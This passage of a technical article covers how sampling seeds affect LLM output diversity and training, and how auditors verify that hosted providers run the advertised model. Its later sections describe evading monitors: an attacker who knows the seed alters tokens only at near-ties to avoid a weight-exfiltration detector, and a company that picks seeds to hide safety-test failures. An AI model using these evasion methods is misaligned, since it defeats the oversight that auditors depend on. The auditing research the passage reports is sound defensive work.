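Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, get a similar effect from instructions alone. They tell the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. Many models add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one.

Without a random string, models are poor at choosing at random. The team asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to flip a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, in ten rounds of 100 flips. The reported distance from the correct distribution was 0.117 in every round, exactly what 100 tails out of 100 would give. With the random string, the distance fell to 0.0096, equivalent to missing the target by about 13 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, missed by about 5 points, no more than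 a pseudorandom generator does by chance in 100 flips.

The arithmetic works because adding many slightly biased characters removes most of the bias. Suppose each character has an even code 70% of the time, independently of the others. The sum of ten codes is then even with probability

$$\frac{1+(0.7-0.3)^{10}}{2}\approx 0.50005.$$

The characters a model writes aren't fully independent, and Misaki and Akiba prove a separate result for that case, using a more complex formula than a sum. Neither result helps if the model always writes the same string, or if it uses only the first character and that character never changes. Misaki and Akiba also found that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong.

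On open-ended requests, the improvement was smaller. Of eight DeepSeek-R1 answers to the same request, an average of 4.7 were distinct with a plain instruction to be diverse, 5.6 at a higher temperature and 6.2 with the random string. A score that also includes quality was slightly better with the higher temperature, at 6.03 against 5.92.

The randomness in the model's string comes from the sampler, so running the same prompt twice with the same seed gives the same string and the same answer, as does greedy decoding. The string moves the random choice from words for which training has left a strong preference, such as "tails", to characters for which the preference is weaker.

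### Lists, stated probabilities and dice

In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model for several answers at once, each with a probability, for example five jokes about coffee. The model can see its earlier jokes while it writes the next, so it can avoid repeating them. Even one fixed seed therefore gives five different jokes, although a second run with that seed gives the same five.

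Verbalized sampling produced creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. For the Tulu model after preference training, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, while direct requests kept less than a quarter.

Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking only for all the answers worked about as well. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct answers when asked for a list and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

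Geng and colleagues' method, Gacha Decoding, uses random numbers from outside the model. The model first decides which choices will shape the response, such as a story's setting and narrator. For each choice, it lists at least 24 options, and a program picks one at random before the model lists options for the next. After four choices, the program picks one of eight overall plans, and the model writes the response. With 24 options each time, this gives up to $24^4\times8$, or about 2.7 million, combinations. Letting the model pick from its own lists instead of the program roughly halved the diversity of chat answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, because the model kept choosing options near the middle.

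The team also tested several methods with greedy decoding, which shows how much each relies on the sampler. The table gives Vendi scores for 128 responses per request from GPT-OSS-120B.

| Method | Chat, temperature 1 | Chat, greedy | Stories, temperature 1 | Stories, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2.41 | – | 5.25 | – |
| Random string in the prompt | 3.35 | 3.08 | 5.12 | 4.74 |
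| Random persona in the prompt | 4.64 | 4.64 | 6.71 | 6.58 |
| List of answers | 7.62 | 4.71 | 1.93 | 0.06 |
| Verbalized sampling | 6.07 | 3.83 | 4.49 | 0.65 |
| Gacha Decoding | 10.08 | 9.62 | 9.44 | 9.20 |

Methods with an outside source of randomness barely needed the sampler. List-based methods lost much of their variety in chat, and their greedy stories often turned into nonsense that failed the quality check. Giving the model a random string worked no better than asking it directly for stories. A program supplied the string in this test, whereas in Misaki and Akiba's main method the model writes it.

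Gacha Decoding takes about seven calls to the model per response. It also produces more weak answers. With Claude Opus 4.8, 80% of its chat responses passed the quality check, compared with 95% for direct requests. But across five Qwen models, its responses were more varied when the model was better at following instructions, while direct chat answers tended to become less varied.

All these methods change the prompt and therefore the distribution of single responses, which an ordinary seed does not change. This is useful to someone who wants ideas. But an evaluator who wants to know how often users will get answer C still has to send the users' own prompts with fresh seeds, because adding a random string to a prompt can change how often the model gives C.

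### When seeds affect training

A seed can't collapse a model that has finished training, but it can affect one that learns from its own outputs. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, scores attempt $i$ at a problem against its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's average and standard deviation. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If eight attempts share a seed, their rewards are equal and every $A_i$ is zero. With fresh draws and a success rate of $p$, all eight rewards are equal with probability

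$$p^8+(1-p)^8,$$

which is 0.8% when $p$ is 0.5. SGLang's default seed of 42 makes it easy to share a seed by accident.

Sharing a seed in this way wastes computation but doesn't narrow the model, because a score of zero doesn't push the model either way. Collapse can stall training in the same way even when each attempt has its own seed. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, or fails 99% of the time, all eight attempts get the same reward in 92% of groups. *PRISM* (2026) describes how improvement stops once a model's attempts become variants of one solution.

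Eight different seeds are enough within a group, but reusing them on every pass through the problems could limit what the model discovers. Suppose only answer C earns a reward. Eight draws have a 17% chance of missing it. With fresh seeds on each pass, the chance of missing it on all five passes is about 0.01%. With the same eight seeds, a miss on the first pass repeats on every later pass until training on other problems changes the probabilities.

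In supervised training, reusing a seed can make a model's answers less varied. For example, a team might generate 100 training answers to one prompt. With fresh randomness for each answer, about 50 might be A, 30 B and 20 C, and a model trained on them learns roughly those frequencies. If every answer is generated with the same seed, all 100 are the same, and the model learns to give only that answer.

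Text generated with one watermark key has the same problem when prompts repeat. When prompts differ, the key can favour A after one prompt and B after another, so a model that generalises across similar prompts may still learn a varied distribution. The openings of responses are at more risk, because different prompts often share random numbers for the first token. How much this would narrow a real model's output depends on how much its training prompts overlap.

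A fairly small amount of repetitive training data can noticeably affect what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested how repetitive training data affects models' performance in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition problems with each prompting method, used another model to solve them, and trained three small models on the problems and solutions. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% after training on problems from direct requests, but rose to 34.3% with problems from lists and to between 36.1% and 37.5% with versions of verbalized sampling. The direct requests used ordinary sampling, so the drop comes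 from the lack of variety in the models that wrote the problems.

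## Auditing a provider with and without its sampling seed

If a hosted model's answers seem too alike, a customer usually can't tell whether training has narrowed the model's range of answers, the provider is reusing a seed, or the provider is running a different model from the one it advertises. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and they can cut costs by quantising the weights. Customers see only the text, so they may never find out. Providers also make honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The servers failed to sample the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

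An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model and the provider's sampling seed can check a particular answer by working out, token by token, what it should have been. Without the seed, the auditor has to compare many of the provider's answers with many from the trusted copy.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the audit as a statistical question: could both sets of answers have come from the same distribution? The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to the trusted copy, several times each, and calculates

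$$D=s(P,P)+s(Q,Q)-2\,s(P,Q).$$

Here $s(P,P)$ is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, $s(Q,Q)$ is the average between two answers from the provider, and $s(P,Q)$ is the average between one answer from each. Similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token or character. If the distributions are the same, $D$ is zero apart from sampling error.

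With one-token answers, similarity is the probability that two answers match. Suppose the trusted copy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the provider's compressed version does so with probabilities 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16. Then $D=0.38+0.3984-2\times0.388=0.0024$. This distance is too small to detect with one prompt, so the auditor combines many prompts and longer answers. To find out how large $D$ can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the trusted copy and measures the distance between them.

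Gao and colleagues tested the method on 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten 50-token answers per prompt. They compared the original models with quantised and watermarked versions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It nearly always detected when one model replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it missed some swaps about a quarter of the time.

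In summer 2024, the team audited 31 combinations of provider and Llama model across nine companies, at less than a dollar per audit, and 11 failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its answers seemed less varied than those of the original weights. The test can't identify the cause, which might be a lower temperature, quantisation or something else. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

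Other auditors had mostly compared benchmark scores under greedy decoding. Gao and colleagues object that this checks only the most likely token at each step. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 would pass as the original if the original also ranks A first, even if the two models' probabilities differ.

The reference answers can come from a model's official service instead of open weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test this way to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. On two benchmarks, the answers that one of these services sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official ones. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the answers it compares.

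### When the provider reuses a seed

Gao and colleagues' test needs several independent answers to each prompt. Suppose an honest provider runs the right model but starts every request from the same seed. Its ten answers to a prompt are identical, so $s(Q,Q)$ is 1 instead of 0.38, and $D$ averages $0.38+1-0.76=0.62$, about 260 times the distance the compressed model produced. The test would therefore fail this honest provider, and it would also fail one that used a plain Gumbel-max watermark. If the auditor discards the duplicates, only one answer per prompt remains and $s(Q,Q)$ can't be calculated.

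Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the provider. The auditor draws 100 answers to the same prompt from the trusted copy and gives every answer a score. To compute it, the auditor ranks the possible tokens at each step from likeliest to least likely, takes the logarithm of the chosen token's rank, and averages over the answer. An answer made of unlikely words therefore scores high. The provider's answer then gets a position between 0 and 1:

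$$r=\frac{1}{100}\Big(\#\{\text{lower scores}\}+U\cdot\#\{\text{equal scores}\}\Big),$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

In the example, about 50 of the 100 reference answers are A, 30 are B and 20 are C. If the provider answers B, 50 reference answers score lower and 30 score the same, so $r$ falls between 0.5 and 0.8. An answer of A gives a value below 0.5, and C gives one above 0.8. This is inverse transform sampling in reverse, because it turns a token into a random number that is uniform between 0 and 1 if the provider runs the right model. If the provider's model instead gives A 70% of the time, 70% of the values fall below 0.5. The Cramér–von Mises test then measures how unevenly the values from all the prompts are spread.

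Zhu and colleagues compared this method with Gao and colleagues' test, using 100 requests to the provider for each. They simulated a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model, and averaged the detection rate as the share of substituted requests ranged from 0% to 100%.

| What the provider substitutes | Rank-based test | Gao and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 63% |
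| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 59% | 50% |
| 4-bit Gemma 2 9B | 39% | 21% |
| 8-bit versions of these models | 5–13% | 4–16% |
| The right model with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 86–90% | 75–82% |

Both tests had a false-alarm rate of about 5% and were nearly useless for detecting most 8-bit versions. The rank-based test was less sensitive to formatting. When Zhu and colleagues checked Mistral 7B on one commercial service, Gao and colleagues' test rejected it every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%.

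Asking each prompt once doesn't fully protect the rank-based test from a reused seed, because unrelated prompts then share the same noise, as *Break Step* (2026) describes. Suppose an honest provider uses inverse transform sampling, lists the most likely tokens first and draws 0.9 for the first token of every request. If all the answers are one token long and have probabilities like those of A, B and C, every answer is C and every $r$ lies above 0.8. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the provider has replaced the model. With Gumbel-max the distortion would probably be smaller, because the noise is tied to particular tokens, and a token that is likely after one prompt may be unlikely after another. An auditor who can set the seed can avoid the problem by sending a different seed with each request.

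### Finding a watermark by counting repeats

Repeated answers can also be what the auditor is looking for. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, used them to detect Kuditipudi and colleagues' watermark, in which two responses to the same prompt are identical if they start at the same place in the list of random numbers. If the list has $M$ starting places, $n$ responses contain on average

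$$M\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac1M\right)^n\right)$$

different texts. A thousand responses therefore contain about 251 different texts if $M$ is 256, and about 791 if $M$ is 2,048. An ordinary model that writes 50 tokens after an open-ended prompt should produce almost no duplicates.

Gloaguen and colleagues collected 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of" from each model. Their test reliably detected the watermark, even with 2,048 starting places, at an estimated cost of 30 cents. But it can't distinguish this watermark from a small pool of seeds, because a provider that picks each seed at random from 256 values produces exactly the same pattern of repeats.

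Mode collapse can also cause duplicates, but these become rarer in longer responses because each extra uncertain token gives two responses another chance to differ. Two responses sampled with the same noise stay identical at any length. Claude 3 was so repetitive on this prompt that the team had to compare 75 tokens instead of 50.

Another of the team's tests targets watermarks that switch to fresh randomness when a window of tokens repeats. The auditor asks the model to copy a random string and then choose between two fruits. If the provider keeps its record of used windows between requests, the key influences only the first choice, and later choices reflect the model's true preference. The auditor compares these later choices with choices made after the record has expired. If the frequencies differ, a key must have influenced some of the choices.

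None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. These results date from 2024 and don't cover the companies' current models. The team acknowledges that the tests could miss a scheme built on a new idea, such as the undetectable watermark of Christ and colleagues.

### Replaying an answer with its seed

An auditor who knows the seed can make a much more specific check. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, doesn't ask the trusted copy to write its own answer, because one rounding difference could send the two texts in different directions. It instead checks each token of the provider's text in turn:

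1. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer into the trusted copy. One pass gives the logits at every position, often at three to five times the speed of generating text.
2. The auditor uses the seed to regenerate the Gumbel noise for every position.
3. At each position, the auditor adds the noise to the logits and finds the token $\hat t$ with the largest sum, which the provider should have chosen.
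4. The auditor measures how far the provider's actual token $t^*$ falls short of it:

$$\delta=(z_{\hat t}+T\,G_{\hat t})-(z_{t^*}+T\,G_{t^*}).$$

This is the earlier Gumbel-max rule multiplied by the temperature $T$, which doesn't change which token is chosen. The auditor caps very large gaps and averages $\delta$ over many tokens.

In the earlier Gumbel-max example at temperature 1, the noisy sums for A, B and C were −0.88, 0.30 and −1.10. The gap is zero if the provider's text has B at that position, about 1.2 if it has A, and about 1.4 if it has C. All three tokens are plausible, so an auditor without the seed could not object to any of them, but an auditor with the seed would find A and C suspicious. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B correctly on various machines, only about one token in a thousand had a gap above 0.15. With 4-bit weights, about one in a hundred had a gap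 above 1.

A single large gap is weak evidence, because the wrong model usually picks the right token. In the team's measurements, over 98% of tokens matched for an honest provider in most set-ups, and 92% to 93% matched with 4-bit weights. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% matched, because most tokens in ordinary text are so predictable that the noise rarely changes which one is picked.

The evidence therefore has to build up over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty set-up has a higher average gap than a batch from an honest provider. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested. The 8-bit cache stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens with less precision.

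| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.769 |

With 300 tokens (a few paragraphs), the auditor can almost always tell 4-bit weights from the original. A few thousand tokens are enough to detect 8-bit weights, which the rank-based test mostly missed. The replay also takes less compute, since the auditor runs one pass over each answer instead of generating 100 reference answers per prompt.

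Cheating is also harder when the auditor knows the seed. Karvonen and colleagues considered a simpler check that needs no seed and measures how improbable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy. A provider running 4-bit weights can defeat this check by lowering the temperature to 0.89, which returns the average to the value expected from an honest provider. The check then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

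### Honest differences between machines

The temperature results in the table are poor because the honest answers came from a mixture of GPU types and configurations. Rounding differs between these setups, and its effects are hard to distinguish from those of a 0.1 increase in temperature. When the provider and auditor used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the increase. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, mixing setups made almost no difference.

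The auditor has to decide which differences count as honest. A popular Hugging Face library ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the correct weights, but only 95% of its tokens matched, and its largest gaps were about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group for their main results. Including it would make an auditor less likely to accuse a provider that uses the library, but the auditor would also miss more real changes.

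The choice of statistic also matters for rare faults. The team simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and picked one of the top two tokens at random. Averaging the gaps didn't reveal the bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but counting only the most extreme gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. An auditor can calculate several such statistics from the same replay with almost no extra computation.

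Bit-for-bit repeatable servers would make these judgements unnecessary, because the auditor could check that the outputs are identical. *EigenAI* (2026) describes such a system, in which two machines with the same type of GPU produced identical results in all 10,000 runs. Another GPU type gave slightly different logits, so the system needs separate auditors for each type.

Constant monitoring also makes false alarms hard to avoid. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found a mismatch in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens from honest servers, but at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of their complete responses. An auditor who raised an alarm at every mismatch would end up accusing every honest provider. If the monitoring never stops, a stricter threshold only delays the first false alarm.

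Their solution is a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After response $j$, the auditor multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda_j(A_j-q),$$

where $A_j$ is 1 if the response has a mismatch with a large gap and 0 if it doesn't, $q$ is a cautious upper estimate of how often this happens on an honest server, and $\lambda_j$ is a stake that the auditor sets before seeing the response. On an honest server this factor averages at most 1, so the evidence doesn't tend to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for a mistake in estimating $q$ brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software stay like those that the auditor used for calibration.

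### Five providers of Llama 3.1 8B

Karvonen and colleagues tried their method on five commercial services in November 2025. They couldn't rely on the services to share seeds, so they requested greedy answers, which involve no sampling noise, to 2,000 prompts. They compared about 500,000 tokens from each service with reference versions they ran themselves at different precisions.

Groq's answers were close to those of the original 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit version, as each provider advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. The team later found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older format for chat messages, with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that something differs from the reference, not that the provider runs a worse model, and finding the cause takes further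 investigation.

A provider could pass this greedy audit by running the proper model only for requests at temperature 0. To audit ordinary sampled answers, the auditor needs the seed, the exact sampling code and the weights. vLLM publishes its sampling code and accepts a seed with each request, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend it as a common standard. Customers of the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't have the weights, so only the companies, or someone they trust with the weights, could run this audit. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding. To replay an answer generated this way, the auditor would need a record of which drafted tokens the main model accepted.

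### What a successful replay proves

A successful replay is good evidence that the provider produced the text with the stated model, settings and seed. Karvonen and colleagues also designed Activation-DiFR, which needs no seed. The provider instead sends a compressed record of the network's internal calculations, and the method can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. Without a seed, though, it can't establish that the sampler chose the words, because a provider could write any text it liked, run the proper model over it and send a matching record.

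The replay doesn't show what the model would output with another seed. Even if the replay confirms answer A in the provider's transcript, the model may still give the harmful answer C one time in five. An auditor needs many draws to find that out, as in the refusal tests. Comparing sets of answers tests the whole distribution, but it can't establish how the provider produced any particular answer.

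Even a procedure that the provider followed exactly can be misleading if the provider was free to choose the seed. Suppose a company wants to publish a flattering answer that its model gives 5% of the time. Among 100 seeds, at least one produces this answer with probability

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx0.994.$$

The company publishes that seed and deletes the rest. Every auditor who replays the answer will find that each token matches.

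The risk of cheating grows with the number of seeds the company may choose. Suppose a safety test has 100 prompts and the model fails each of them 10% of the time. An honest run would show about ten failures. If the company may pick a separate seed for each prompt, it can redraw only the failures and get a perfect record with about 111 answers. If a fixed rule derives all 100 seeds from one master seed, a perfect run has probability $0.9^{100}$, and the company would have to try about 38,000 master seeds. A fixed rule makes cheating take more computation but doesn't prevent it, especially if the company only wants to reduce ten failures to five.

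An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can catch the crudest form of seed-picking, where the company chooses a flattering seed for every prompt, by combining the two kinds of audit. Each answer passes the replay, but together the answers don't look like random draws from the model. For example, a hundred refusals in a row would be very unlikely if the trusted copy refuses only 90% of the time.

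### Who should choose the seed

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to choose the seeds after the provider has fixed the model and settings, so the provider cannot search for a favorable combination.

An auditor could abuse this power too. Someone who wants to embarrass a company can try seeds on a copy of the model until one gives a terrible answer, then present that answer as a reproducible failure. The answer would be genuine, but readers would not know how rare it is. The provider and the auditor therefore both have a reason to want seeds that neither controls.

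A provider can commit to its seeds in advance by publishing a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different seeds. It must do this before it knows the prompts, or it can search for good seeds first and then commit to them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which deals with proofs that a server ran a model correctly, describes the same weakness in commitments, which prevent later changes but don't stop someone from trying many candidates first. A provider can cheat just as effectively by registering many commitments and later presenting only the best one.

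The provider and the auditor can also create the seed together. The provider commits to a secret number, the auditor replies with another number, and a hash of both becomes the seed. Neither can steer the result, because each picks its number without knowing the other's. If the provider then refuses to reveal its number, the auditor has to count that as a failed audit, because otherwise the provider could reject every seed it dislikes.

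For a public audit, the random number can come from a beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random value on a fixed schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a system that uses a beacon when people reveal part of a private dataset as evidence of its quality. The owner commits to the whole dataset, and a beacon value that appears a few seconds later determines which items to reveal. The same arrangement would work for seeds if the provider committed to the model, prompts, settings and the rule for deriving seeds, then used the next beacon value as the master seed.

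Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the beacon selects 100, the owner escapes detection 35% of the time. An owner who secretly registers five versions and shows only the luckiest escapes 88% of the time. To prevent such retries, they require each audit to have a name agreed in advance, and independent servers to accept only one commitment under that name. An auditor who checks those servers directly can also discover an attempt that the owner abandoned.

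### Secrecy and records

An auditor needs the seed to replay a response, but an attacker who learns it too early can use it to avoid detection. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues studied a compromised server that alters some of its tokens. When the attacker couldn't see the sampling noise, the alterations often produced large gaps, and the monitor raised an alarm after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model. When the attacker knew the seed, it could alter tokens only at near-ties, where rounding errors also occur on an uncompromised server. The monitor failed to detect the most cautious of these attacks within 250 responses. A provider could keep the seeds on a separate machine that makes the final choice of token, so that a break-in on the main server doesn't expose them.

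A carelessly made commitment can leak the seed. If the seed is a number from 0 to 99, anyone can hash all hundred possibilities and see which one matches. Karamuk and colleagues avoid this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each item before hashing it. With a separate salt for each seed, the provider can reveal one seed without exposing the rest.

Watermark keys are harder to share than seeds. In principle, an auditor could replay keyed sampling as Token-DiFR replays a seed, since the key and the preceding tokens determine the noise. But the provider uses the same key for all its watermarked text, and anyone who has it can check which changes would remove the watermark. A seed is of almost no use once the answer is public. A provider would therefore give a watermark key only to an auditor it trusts. If the watermark also uses fresh randomness, as SynthID-Text and TextSeal do,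 the provider would have to record that randomness too.

Replay also depends on complete records. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that repeating a prompt doesn't reproduce the answer if the random generator has advanced, so the auditor has to restore the generator's state. With a global seed, the auditor needs to know every earlier request and the order in which they drew random numbers. A separate seed for each request removes that need. The record also needs the exact model version, the full prompt including the hidden system message and chat format, the temperature and truncation settings, and the software and GPU type. As the Llama study showed, an outdated chat format alone can make an honest provider look suspicious.

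These records take little space. A typical seed fits in eight bytes, so a service that answers a million requests a day would store eight megabytes of seeds a day. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because an auditor who replays a customer's answer has to read the customer's prompt. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a system for auditing providers without revealing their weights, has the auditor pose as an ordinary customer and send its own queries. It also lets the provider delete its logs after a set time if nobody requests an audit. A provider that recognises the auditor can run the proper model for the auditor alone, so the auditor's queries have to look like those of other customers. A seed parameter that no other customer sends would give the auditor away.
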